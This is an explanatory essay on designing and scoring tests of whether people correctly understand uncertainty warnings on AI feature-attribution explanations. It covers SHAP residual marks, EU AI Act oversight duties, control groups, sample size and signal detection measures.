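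The certainty percentage is easy to misread. For a claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as its construction used, the display showed the verdict "False" with 31 per cent certainty. Warren and colleagues calculated certainty from entropy, which measures how evenly the model divides its probability between "True" and "False", so a low score means that the division is fairly even. A reader could instead infer that the claim had a 69 per cent chance of being true, and wrongly conclude that the model favoured that answer.

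An earlier evaluation of the same kind of explanation measured only preferences. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) asked people to rank explanations by helpfulness, with 1 as the best rank. Two versions of their method had average ranks of 1.87 and 1.89, compared with 2.03 for a simpler prompt.

All this evidence is indirect. The uncertainty in all three studies was about the prediction, and someone who doubts a prediction needs to check different things from someone who doubts a bar in the explanation. The participants were also lay people, and the researchers did not score whether they understood the uncertainty figures.

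### Whether decisions are all that matters

People may not need to understand a warning to decide well. The SHAP charts in Papantonis and Belle's study improved understanding but not accuracy, and the hospital staff who misread the shaded bands on their forecasts still found the days that needed action. If people can follow a simple rule, such as checking whenever a mark appears, teaching them what the mark means takes time and may not improve their decisions.

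But checking marked bars works only while the marks coincide with misleading explanations. Suppose an analyst checks every bar with a high residual because she believes it signals an unreliable prediction. In the company's current model, most misleading bars involve interactions, so she checks 80 per cent of the misleading explanations and 10 per cent of the sound ones, at a cost of 64. The company then introduces a second model for a new region, where interactions are common and harmless, and the misleading bars belong to features whose effects have levelled off. With the same habit, she now checks 10 per cent of the misleading explanations and 40 per cent of the sound ones, at a cost of 214.

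If nine in ten cases still come from the first model, her average cost is 79 per 100 explanations. That looks like a success compared with 200, even though she would do better in the new region with no warning. An analyst who knew what a residual measures could have predicted this failure before it caused any losses.

An explanation can also change how people reason without changing their average accuracy. In Weerts and colleagues' income experiment, 102 undergraduates were right 61 per cent of the time with SHAP bars and 59 per cent without, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. The experiment on mathematics results also found no significant difference in accuracy, but the bars changed which features people wrote about. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that reprints the fact-checking study,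 treats an explanation's usefulness and its faithfulness to the model as separate qualities, because a readable and persuasive explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

The objection is strongest when the model, the cases and the decision stay the same and someone monitors the results. It is much weaker for a data scientist who uses an explanation to decide which features to keep or whether to deploy a model, because the consequences may take months to appear.

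### What European law requires

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to interpret its output correctly. One factor to consider is which tools exist for interpreting that output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, and to disregard or reverse the output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

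Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, not to guarantee that every overseer does. It does not mention explanation warnings or set a minimum level of comprehension. But if overseers need a warning to interpret the output and most of them misread it, the provider would have difficulty arguing that the design enables correct interpretation. This is an inference from the text, not settled law.

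The requirement does not yet apply. It was due to cover high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the publication date as 24 July 2026, with entry into force three days later. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists recruitment and credit scoring among the stand-alone uses, so the recruiter's and loan officer's software would probably come under the earlier date.

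## Designing a test of comprehension

A provider who must enable overseers to interpret a system correctly will want evidence that its warnings work. The studies described so far contain useful parts of a test but not a complete one. A designer can build one in six steps:

1. Write the answer key.
2. Build cases in which the model's behaviour is known exactly.
3. Write questions that people will answer differently if they have misread the warning.
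4. Choose comparison groups.
5. Decide whom to recruit and whom, if anyone, to exclude.
6. Calculate how many people the test needs.

The example below tests a mark for Shapley residuals, but the steps are the same for an attribution interval or a fidelity score.

### An answer key that the designer can prove

The designer writes the answer key first, because anyone who writes it after seeing the answers may be tempted to accept a popular misreading. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) guarded against a similar temptation by registering their hypotheses and statistical tests before they collected data. A designer can register the answer key in the same way.

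The correct answer to some questions will be "cannot be told from the display". The designer should be able to justify that answer by naming two models that produce the same display but behave differently. The three models below all have independent features with an average of 0, and each model's prediction is explained for the input (1, 1, 1).

| Model | Output | Bars | Features with a residual | Output if x₂ rises to 2 |
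|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | none | 4 |
| x₁ + 2x₂x₃ | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | x₂ and x₃ | 5 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2x₂x₃ | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | x₂ and x₃ | 3 |

Without marks, the three charts are identical, so nobody can tell from them what happens when x₂ rises. Marking every bar that has a residual lets a reader distinguish the first model from the other two. But the second and third models still look the same, and even their residuals are the same size. The correct answer for a marked bar is therefore "cannot be told."

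An unmarked bar doesn't justify a forecast either, since the feature's effect may level off or reverse. The test can rule this out by telling participants that each extra unit of a feature changes the output by the same amount while the other features stay fixed. This is true of all three models. Participants also need to know that every feature averages 0 and that the software has computed the bars and marks exactly. An unmarked bar of 1 then means that one more unit of the feature adds 1 to the output, whatever the other features are, so the output rises from 3 to 4.

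The rule makes the test easier to score but less realistic. Many models used in practice contain curves, and for those the correct answer would be "cannot be told" for unmarked bars as well.

### Cases whose behaviour is known

The simplest way to know how a model behaves is to write its formula by hand. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that used handwritten formulas about the health of imaginary aliens. In one task, participants saw an alien's measurements, its medical risk score and a set of attribution values. One measurement then changed, and participants had to say whether the risk had gone up or down. The researchers could check each answer by putting the new measurement into the formula.

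They chose aliens because participants could not know anything about alien physiology and would have to rely on the explanation. They also attributed the explanations to an "alien researcher" and never mentioned AI, so that participants' opinions of AI would not influence the results. A test of a residual mark could use a similar story, with invented names in place of x₁, x₂ and x₃, because real names such as "crime rate" or "glucose" would encourage people to answer from general knowledge.

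Participants' prior knowledge can also affect tests that use images. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, describe an earlier study with photographs in which some participants began to reason about horse-riding equipment, which suggests that they knew more about the subject than others. Their software draws two kinds of abstract animal, each made of eight blocks. The two kinds differ in arm position, and a researcher can add other clues, for example by making one kind blue more often than the other.

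Researchers need to check that such cases are neither too easy nor too hard before using them to compare explanations. Schuessler and colleagues showed 30 people a grid of animals sorted by the model's output, without any other explanation, and asked which patterns the model used. While 83 per cent recognised the role of the arms, only 43 per cent found the planted colour clue and 47 per cent the planted rotation clue. Because more than half missed each planted clue, a good explanation could still have improved the score.

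A model trained on planted clues may not use them as the researcher intended. In the later study, which used the same software, Sixt and colleagues therefore changed one attribute at a time and recorded how often the model's prediction flipped. Changing the position of the legs (the later paper's name for the arms) flipped 41.7 per cent of predictions, the animal's colour 7.1 per cent and the shape of the blocks 3.9 per cent. The background, which had no connection with the kind of animal, still flipped 2.6 per cent, but the researchers counted it as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction. That decision is reasonable, but it makes the answer key depend on a judgement that a handwritten formula would have avoided.

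The display can also contradict the answer key. One group in that study saw counterfactual images, which the software had altered step by step to change the model's output. Only 79 per cent of this group correctly called the background irrelevant, compared with 96 per cent of those who saw the plain grid. The alterations slightly changed the background colour, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this concluded that the background mattered, a mistake partly caused by the images. Designers should check the key against what appears on the screen as well as against the model.

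Participants can learn the answers from practice cases. Nofshin and colleagues gave participants ten practice cases with the right answers before the 30 test cases. In the task about changed measurements, some participants worked out from these how each measurement affected the risk, and did well without using the explanation. A test of a warning should therefore not give feedback on practice cases from the model used in the test. For a similar reason, Xuan and colleagues changed the disease and the person with every explanation.

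### A sample item set

The items below use the first two models in the table above. Participants answer the same questions about two charts, which appear some distance apart in the test and have different invented names. The right answers assume that residual marks accompany the bars and that participants know the rule about equal steps.

| Item | Question | Right answer for x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | Right answer for x₁ + 2x₂x₃ |
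|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Which feature has the longest bar? | None, they are equal | None, they are equal |
| Inference about x₂ | x₂ rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay at 1. What happens to the output? | It rises by 1 | Cannot be told |
| Inference about x₁ | x₁ rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay at 1. What happens to the output? | It rises by 1 | It rises by 1 |
| Limits | Is this output more likely to be wrong than the model's other outputs? | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
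| Confidence | How sure are you of your answer, from 0 to 100? (after every item) | No right answer | No right answer |

The reading item identifies people who cannot read the chart, whose other answers are therefore weak evidence of how they interpret the warning. The two inference items offer five answers: the output falls, stays the same, rises by 1, rises by 2, or cannot be told. Each wrong answer about x₂ in the second model suggests a different mistake. A participant who answers "rises by 1" has probably ignored the mark and treated the bar as a forecast, while one who answers "stays the same" may have taken the mark to mean that x₂ does not matter. "Rises by 2" is true of this model, but a participant could only have guessed it, because the third model has the same display and its output would not change.

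The item about x₁ tests whether readers doubt only the marked bars. A reader who distrusts the whole chart because x₂ is marked will also answer "cannot be told" for x₁. The limits item identifies readers who think a mark on a bar means the prediction is unreliable.

Every item except the reading item has to include "cannot be told" as an option, as the quizzes by Xuan and colleagues and by Collaris and colleagues did. The instructions should say that this is sometimes the right answer, because people are reluctant to choose it. On the main question, it must be wrong about as often as it is right, or a participant could score well by always choosing it.

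The main question is the one about x₂, and one pair of charts is not enough to measure anyone's comprehension. Six pairs, each with one additive model and one interacting model, give 12 answers per person. The designer can vary the size of the bars, the position of the marks and the type of interaction, using models like the second and the third. A participant who ignores the marks and always reads the bar as a forecast will get six of the 12 right, and so will one who always answers "cannot be told".

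Questions about decisions are a poor substitute for comprehension items. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, so an answer about deployment would not have revealed whether they had found the bias. If the warning has to improve a decision, the test can add a decision task after the comprehension items, so that it does not influence the answers to them.

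Xuan and colleagues tested their questions on 12 researchers from their own centre, to refine the wording, and then on 15 people from Prolific. Two similar rounds would show whether participants misunderstand the question itself, for instance by overlooking that the other features stay at 1.

### Four comparison groups

Everyone in the test answers the same questions about the same models, and the designer randomly assigns each person to one of four displays.

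| Group | Display | What a comparison with the true warning shows |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | Bars only | Whether the marks change how people read the bars |
| True warning | Bars with marks on the features that have a residual | |
| Random warning | The same marks, shuffled among the charts | Whether people use the information in the marks or react to seeing a mark |
| General caution | Bars under the sentence "These bars can hide how features work together" | Whether the marks do better than a sentence that costs nothing to compute |

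Without the first group, the designer could blame the warning for mistakes that people would have made anyway. The test needs the random group because any mark can make people hesitate, as a meaningless score did in the experiment by He and colleagues. The general caution is the easiest alternative to provide, so if it works as well as the marks, there is little reason to compute residuals over every combination of features.

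For a fair comparison, the designer scores all four groups on the main question with the answer key for the true warning. In principle, only the true warning can then raise the average above 50 per cent. Without marks, the two charts in a pair support the same conclusion, so a person who treats them alike gets at most one right. With shuffled marks, even someone who understands the marks perfectly is right only about half the time. The general caution is identical on every chart, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. A test that used only charts from interacting models would be badly designed, because a caution that made everyone answer "cannot be told" would produce a perfect score.

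*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) shows why the designer should measure the control groups' scores instead of assuming they will be 50 per cent. On Mechanical Turk, 796 people each made ten comparisons between two models that estimated the price of Airbnb listings, and chose the one they thought would be more accurate. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both in New York, where the Los Angeles model did worse. Participants saw a bar chart of feature importance for each model, but for some participants the bars were drawn at random.

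| Bars shown | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

The sparse data had eight more features than the dense data, six of them yes-or-no categories. Random bars contain no information about either model, yet people who saw them with the sparse data chose correctly 60.2 per cent of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because that figure represents about 1,000 answers if the researchers divided participants evenly. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people chose the model with the lower displayed error, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. That strategy would have given the right answer in six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones, which fits the results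 closely. The researchers call this speculation and say it needs a separate experiment.

On the sparse data, SHAP's gain was 19.5 percentage points over guessing but only 9.3 points over random bars, so a study without the random group would have overstated the benefit. Ridge regression was only slightly worse than guessing but 13.5 points worse than random bars. In a test of residual marks, people might get a similar clue from the order of the charts or from larger bars in the interacting models. The random group would show that something other than the warning was helping people, but not what it was.

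The other items also need the control groups. Suppose 20 per cent of people without a warning say the output is more likely to be wrong than usual, compared with 45 per cent of those with true marks. The marks have then caused unjustified doubt about the prediction. If shuffled marks have the same effect, people are probably reacting to the presence of a mark, and a less alarming symbol might help. Afterwards, the designer should tell participants who saw shuffled marks that those marks were meaningless.

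### How screening can hide a misreading

Researchers who recruit online often exclude people who fail a quiz about the tutorial. In a test of comprehension, this can remove the people whose mistakes the test should count.

Wang and colleagues disqualified participants in their wine-inspection study who got fewer than five of seven screening questions right, which left 147 of 270. The tutorial covered the ± ranges on the chemical readings and on the system's score, so some participants may have failed because they misread a range.

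A hypothetical example shows how much such a quiz could lead a researcher to underestimate misreading. Suppose that 135 of the 270 people misread the warning, and that 25 of them pass the quiz, along with 122 of the 135 who read it correctly. That makes 147 passes, as in the real study. Only 17 per cent of those who passed misread the warning, so the researcher reports a minor problem even though half of all newcomers misread it.

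Screening can also change which displays reach the main study. Wang and colleagues first drew the uncertainty as violin plots, in which the width of a shape shows how likely each value is. Many pilot participants found these too hard to learn and could not pass the comprehension tests, so the researchers sensibly switched to ± numbers. The pilot had in effect shown that lay people misread one type of warning. If the researchers had kept the violin plots and tested only those who passed, the plots might have seemed easy to understand.

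Nofshin and colleagues lost a similar share of people, with 156 of 287 passing their comprehension checks. One check asked which measurement would most affect an alien's health according to the explanation, which itself tests how people read attribution values. Their results also show that conclusions can depend on which participants remain. They had used simulated participants to predict 17 differences between types of explanation. Seven of these appeared among all the real participants who passed the checks, and 13 appeared among the better-performing half of each group.

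Excluding participants after random assignment causes a further problem, because confusing displays lead to more exclusions than clear ones. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, two of the researchers read participants' written answers and removed those that were copied and pasted or showed a grave misunderstanding of the instructions. Each group started with 80 people. After exclusions, 71 remained in the group shown a plain grid, 62 in the group shown counterfactual images, and 59 in the group shown a third type of explanation, which highlighted parts of images. The last group was right only about 32 per cent of the time, so the exclusions are unlikely to have raised its score much. But the grid and counterfactual groups scored 80.8 and 84.5 per cent, and the counterfactual group had lost twice as many people. If those people would have scored badly, including them could erase the group's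 small advantage.

A designer can exclude careless participants without excluding confused ones. Xuan and colleagues asked three attention-check questions whose answers were on the same page, such as which of four pieces of information a person had given to the model, and excluded only participants who failed at least two. A test of residual marks could use similar checks, which participants can pass without understanding the marks. It could also require participants to read an ordinary bar chart before assigning them to a group. The designer should keep the answers of everyone assigned to a group, including those who misunderstood the tutorial, and treat answers to questions about the warning as results.

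The tutorial should match what users will get at work. If the software will show only a line of text when someone points at the mark, the results of a test that begins with a narrated video will reflect the video as well as the mark.

### Practitioners, online participants and real work

Online participants suit the first round because a designer can recruit enough of them to fill all four groups. But they lack the habits that data scientists have when reading a SHAP chart, so the designer should repeat the test with practitioners before drawing conclusions about practitioners.

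Practitioners can take the synthetic test too. A fraud analyst cannot use her experience of fraud to interpret invented features, but she will still apply any beliefs about SHAP she has picked up at work. If she fails the invented cases, she is probably misreading the chart. If she passes them but fails with real transactions, her knowledge of fraud, the number of features or the pressure of work may be causing the errors.

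A comprehension test can use real tasks. *How can I choose an explainer?*, published in 2021, describes an experiment in which fraud analysts used a real fraud prevention system to decide whether to accept or decline payments to an online retailer when the model was relatively uncertain. They could see the details of each transaction, the model's risk score and an explanation. A designer could add a few comprehension items to some of these cases. If an item asks what would happen if the billing details were different, the designer can find out by running the model on an altered copy of the transaction. The designer still needs a separate answer key for whether the display supports that conclusion.

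Even a realistic test can give an unreliable result. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a study that repeated earlier research on e-commerce fraud with a set-up closer to actual use. The new study reached "drastically different" conclusions and found no evidence that three popular explanation methods helped with the task. The researchers attribute the difference to design choices that had seemed trivial. A synthetic test is much further from actual use than either fraud study, so a good score on it shows that people can understand the warning, not that they will at work.

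A poor score on a synthetic test is more informative than a good one. People who misread a mark on a chart with three bars, after being told that the model contains no curves, are unlikely to do better with 30 bars and no such assurance. Sixt and colleagues similarly argue that a method that does badly on their abstract animals would probably also do badly on natural images with the same difficulties.

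### How many people the test needs

A designer might want to detect a rise in correct answers from 50 per cent without useful marks to 65 per cent with them. A group would average 65 per cent if three in ten people understood the marks and got everything right, while the rest ignored them and got half right. A warning that helped fewer than three in ten people would be hard to recommend.

If every answer came from a different person, the number needed in each group would be

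n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, 0.50 and 0.65. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80 per cent. The result is 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167 answers per group.

Twelve answers from one person contain less information than 12 answers from different people, because someone who understands the first mark will probably understand the next. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers from the same person are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person is always right or always wrong. To allow for it, multiply the number of answers by

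1 + (number of items − 1) × correlation

With 12 items and a correlation of 0.2, the number of answers needed is multiplied by 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2. The test then needs 167 × 3.2, or about 534 answers per group. Dividing by 12 gives 45 people per group, or 180 for all four. The correlation of 0.2 is assumed, but it is plausible because the mixture of people described above would produce a correlation of about 0.16. A pilot study can provide a better estimate.

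| Items per person | People per group if the correlation is 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 67 | 92 |
| 12 | 30 | 45 | 76 |
| 24 | 23 | 39 | 71 |

Doubling the test from 12 to 24 items saves only six people per group at a correlation of 0.2, and tired participants may answer the later items carelessly. Using fewer than 12 items is also risky, because Dinu and colleagues found that differences between items affected the results more than differences between people did. With only four, one odd chart could decide the outcome. The formula above does not allow for differences between items, so the analysis should include a term for each item as well as each person, as theirs did.

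The figure of 45 also assumes a single main comparison. The best choice is true marks against random ones, because it isolates the information in the marks. A designer who weights all three comparisons with the true warning equally should divide the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm among them, which raises the requirement to 60 people per group.

Samples of this size are affordable online. Sixt and colleagues spent about 5,000 pounds on their two studies, including preliminary work and software, and estimated that comparing one explanation with the plain grid would cost about 1,400 pounds.

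Practitioners are harder to find, so a designer may have to drop the no-warning and general caution groups and keep only the groups shown true or random marks. With 25 practitioners in each group and the same 12 items, the test could detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, such as 50 against 70 per cent. With ten people in each group, roughly the number Nofshin and colleagues had, the test could detect only differences of about 27 points or more, even with 30 items per person. If a test that small finds no difference between true and random marks, the true marks may still help many users.

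## Scoring the test and acting on the result

Suppose a designer tests two residual marks, a pair of linked rings and a warning triangle. With either mark, people correctly answer "cannot be told" for 80 per cent of the charts from interacting models. For charts from additive models, where the bar does support a forecast, they wrongly give the same answer 30 per cent of the time with the rings and 75 per cent of the time with the triangle. The triangle makes people doubt most charts of both kinds, but the two marks would score equally on a test that used only charts from interacting models.

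A balanced test, with half the charts from each kind of model, works better. If every forecast for an additive chart is correct, people get 75 per cent right with the rings and 52.5 per cent with the triangle. But people shown a faint grey dot that few of them notice could also get 52.5 per cent right, if they answered "cannot be told" for 25 per cent of the interacting charts and 20 per cent of the additive ones. The percentage correct therefore doesn't show whether people are doubting reliable bars, as they do with the triangle, or trusting misleading ones, as they do with the dot.

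The difference matters at work, where charts with and without interactions may not be equally common. If a fifth of the charts involve interactions, people would be right 36 per cent of the time with the triangle and 69 per cent with the dot, although neither mark helps them tell the two kinds apart.

### Separating discrimination from caution

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how readily they say "yes". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains it with tasks such as listening for a tone. A "yes" is a hit when there is a tone and a false alarm when there is none. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. In the test of residual marks, the signal is an interaction, and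 the answer "cannot be told" counts as "yes".

The theory assumes that each chart leaves the reader with some doubt about the bar. The amount varies from chart to chart, following one bell curve for additive charts and another for interacting ones. The reader answers "cannot be told" whenever the doubt exceeds a level called the criterion. A more cautious reader has a lower criterion, which produces more hits but also more false alarms. A reader can get more hits without more false alarms only if the curves overlap less.

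Two formulas turn the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F into measures of discrimination and caution:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The value d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and a d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell the charts apart. The response bias, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the criterion. In this test, a reader with a negative c tends to doubt bars, and one with a positive c tends to trust them.

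| Mark | Hits | False alarms | Correct in a balanced test | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked rings | 80% | 30% | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Triangle | 80% | 75% | 52.5% | 0.17 | −0.76 |
| Faint dot | 25% | 20% | 52.5% | 0.17 | +0.76 |

With a d′ of 1.37, readers shown one chart of each kind side by side would pick out the interacting one about 83 per cent of the time. With a d′ of 0.17, they would do so 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. People are only slightly inclined to doubt when they see the rings, but strongly inclined to when they see the triangle.

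Research on misinformation shows how easily researchers can mistake caution for discrimination. *Bad News* is a browser game that teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques by having them spread false stories. Players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game, which researchers took as evidence that it worked. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a signal detection re-analysis of the earlier experiments. In all but two of them, the game had made people more sceptical of headlines in general without helping them distinguish true from false.

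### What an average d′ can hide

A person who gets all 12 charts right has a hit rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0, which makes d′ infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of charts of each kind before the rates are calculated. With six charts of each kind, the corrected rates for a perfect score are 6.5/7 and 0.5/7, which give a d′ of 2.93. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the same correction to score how well people tell AI teammates from human ones.

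The bell curves may also fit this test poorly. A mark is either there or not, so most errors probably come from misunderstanding it, not from a faint impression of doubt. Half the people who saw the rings might understand them perfectly, while the other half answer "cannot be told" for 60 per cent of the charts regardless of the marks. The group would still average 80 per cent hits and 30 per cent false alarms, but the d′ of 1.37 would not describe anyone in it. The designer should look at each person's hits and false alarms before averaging them. Counting wrong forecasts separately also helps, since "rises by 2" is wrong for an additive chart but is not a false alarm.

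An analysis of all the answers together has to allow for differences between people and between charts. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for multilevel models, which can do this. In its simplest form, such a model is

z(P) = −c + d′ × m

where P is the probability of answering "cannot be told", and m is +½ for an interacting chart and −½ for an additive one. The designer then lets c and d′ vary from person to person and between the groups that saw different displays, and adds a term for each chart. Without the chart terms, one unusually easy chart could make a mark look effective. Wang and colleagues included a random term for each participant in their wine study but none for each wine, so their results generalise more safely to other people than to other wines.

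The choice of test items can also create or hide an apparent benefit. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* points out that a general rise in scepticism looks like an improvement if the false items seemed true at first and the true ones already seemed doubtful. The proportion of true and false items also seems to matter, so a test with equal numbers of marked and unmarked charts may give a poor estimate of how cautious people will be at work, where marks could be rare.

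### Confidence and accuracy

The test also asks people how sure they are of each answer. Suppose someone gives two right answers with 90% and 60% confidence, and two wrong ones with 80% and 50% confidence. Their average confidence is 70%, but only half their answers are right, so they are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Her answers can also be scored on whether she is more confident when she is right. Of the four possible pairs of one right answer and one wrong answer, she was more confident in the right answer in three, which gives a score of 0.75. Guessing would average 0.5. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this ability metacognitive sensitivity and studies it in AI advisers. It suggests that a less accurate adviser can be more useful than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, an analyst who is less confident when she is wrong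 knows when to check. Xuan and colleagues found the opposite, more dangerous pattern for information missing from a chart, where the people who misread it were more confident than those who didn't.

Designers can score confidence and correctness together with a Brier score, the average squared gap between the two, where lower is better. Consider a practitioner who is 90% and 60% confident in two right answers, and 80% and 50% confident in two wrong ones. Her gaps are 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, so her score is 0.265. She would have scored 0.25 by stating 50% confidence every time.

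Confidence ratings are not a substitute for measuring accuracy. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested displays that explain why a model treats a negative-sounding word as a sign of a positive review. Some displays led to more correct judgments, but confidence stayed near the middle of the scale with all of them, so measuring only confidence would have missed the benefit.

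### When no difference means no harm

A designer may also want to show that a mark doesn't make people doubt sound bars. Suppose people without a warning answer "cannot be told" for 26 per cent of the additive charts, and people who see the rings do so for 30 per cent. With 45 people per group, six additive charts each and a correlation of 0.2 between answers from the same person, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +15 points. The difference is not significant, but the rings could still be causing a lot of unnecessary doubt.

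Wang and colleagues' results table puts an equals sign between displays that did not differ significantly, such as plain bars (an average of 12.6 correct decisions out of 15) and bars with ranges (12.0). This gap of four percentage points may be due to chance, but the test did not show that it was. The researchers counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001, which made a real difference even easier to miss.

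An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin set in advance. In the usual version, the 90 per cent confidence interval has to lie entirely inside the margin. For the rings, the interval runs from about −5 to +13 points, so they fail the test with a margin of either 5 or 10 points. The study was too small to rule out differences larger than these margins, and the result doesn't show that the rings are harmful. If the rings truly made no difference, a study would need about 460 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 115 with a margin of 10.

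The equivalence margin should depend on the consequences of a mistake. If 80 of every 100 explanations are sound and each doubt leads to a check, a 5-point rise in the share of sound explanations that practitioners doubt adds four unnecessary checks. A fraud team might accept that, but staff on a hospital ward at night might not. Weerts and colleagues used a margin of five percentage points when they tested for equivalence in their experiment on income predictions.

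Bayesian methods can also provide evidence for the absence of an effect. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) treated differences in accuracy within 1 percentage point as practically equivalent and calculated the probability that the real difference lay outside that range. Seabrooke and colleagues reported a Bayes factor of 0.10 for the misinformation game, so their data were ten times as likely if the game had no effect on discrimination as under the alternative they specified.

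### Matching the remedy to the failure

Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because their criterion for calling an item faulty changes, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults. A designer similarly has to know why people misinterpret a warning before trying to correct the error. The test therefore needs another question, about which bars have a mark, to separate people who misread the display from people who draw the wrong inference.

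| Failure | Signs in the test | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Display misread | People cannot say which bars have a mark | Reword or redraw the warning |
| Inference wrong | They can say which bars have a mark, but answer "rises by 1" or "stays the same" for them | Train people with feedback, or show the interaction itself |
| Warning understood but ignored | d′ is high, but the marks do not change people's decisions | Ask people to decide first, or send flagged cases for a check |
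| Blanket distrust | False alarms are common, and people doubt unmarked bars or the prediction | Say which bars are unaffected, or merge the interacting features |
| Failure persists | d′ stays near zero after these changes | Withhold the affected bars |

None of the studies below tested these remedies on a Shapley residual, so the table is a list of reasonable things to try.

**Rewording and redrawing.** In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), people using a tool that estimated the risk of type 2 diabetes generally understood familiar charts faster than unusual ones. One participant said that a chart of the main risk drivers made sense, but not at first glance. This supports choosing a familiar format, though people can grasp a chart quickly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

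New wording may change practitioners' caution more than their ability to discriminate. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors affected their willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants. If milder wording removed the triangle's bias but left d′ at 0.17, the percentage correct in a balanced test would rise only from 52.5 to 53.3.

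The closest evidence on training in these sources comes from the misinformation game, and it is discouraging. In one of the two experiments where discrimination had improved, all 1,002 participants, who were in India, saw the same set of headlines before the game and a second set afterwards, which may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants, varied which set came first, and found no significant change in discrimination or bias. In another study they summarize, players also did feedback exercises, and discrimination improved by only 0.06 standard deviations.

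Training may work better for residuals than for fake news, because learning what a mark means is much easier than spotting a false story. The training should include both bars that support a forecast and bars that do not, since people who see only misleading examples may learn to distrust every chart. The designer should then test the trainees on new models.

### Warnings that people understand but ignore

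*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people both to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and to act on the distinction. An analyst may understand the warning on a bar but be too busy to check the bar. A test can detect this by recording her decision before and after the warning appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) scores reliance on AI advice from the initial decision, the advice and the final decision, and notes that the score is uninformative when the initial decision already agrees with the advice. Similarly, if an analyst had already planned to check the bar, her decisions don't show whether she used the warning.

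Asking people for an initial decision before they see the AI's answer can also be a remedy. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a prompt or delay that interrupts quick acceptance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three such designs reduced over-reliance compared with two simple types of explanation. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more.

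The benefit may partly reflect greater caution, because the forcing designs also made people rely less on correct predictions, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk, particularly among people less inclined to effortful thinking.

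A useful prompt for a residual would ask the analyst to predict how the output will change if x₂ rises, then run the model to show her the result. This would test the inference she is likely to draw from the bar. The prompt should appear only on marked bars that matter to the decision, because analysts who see it on every chart will probably start clicking through it.

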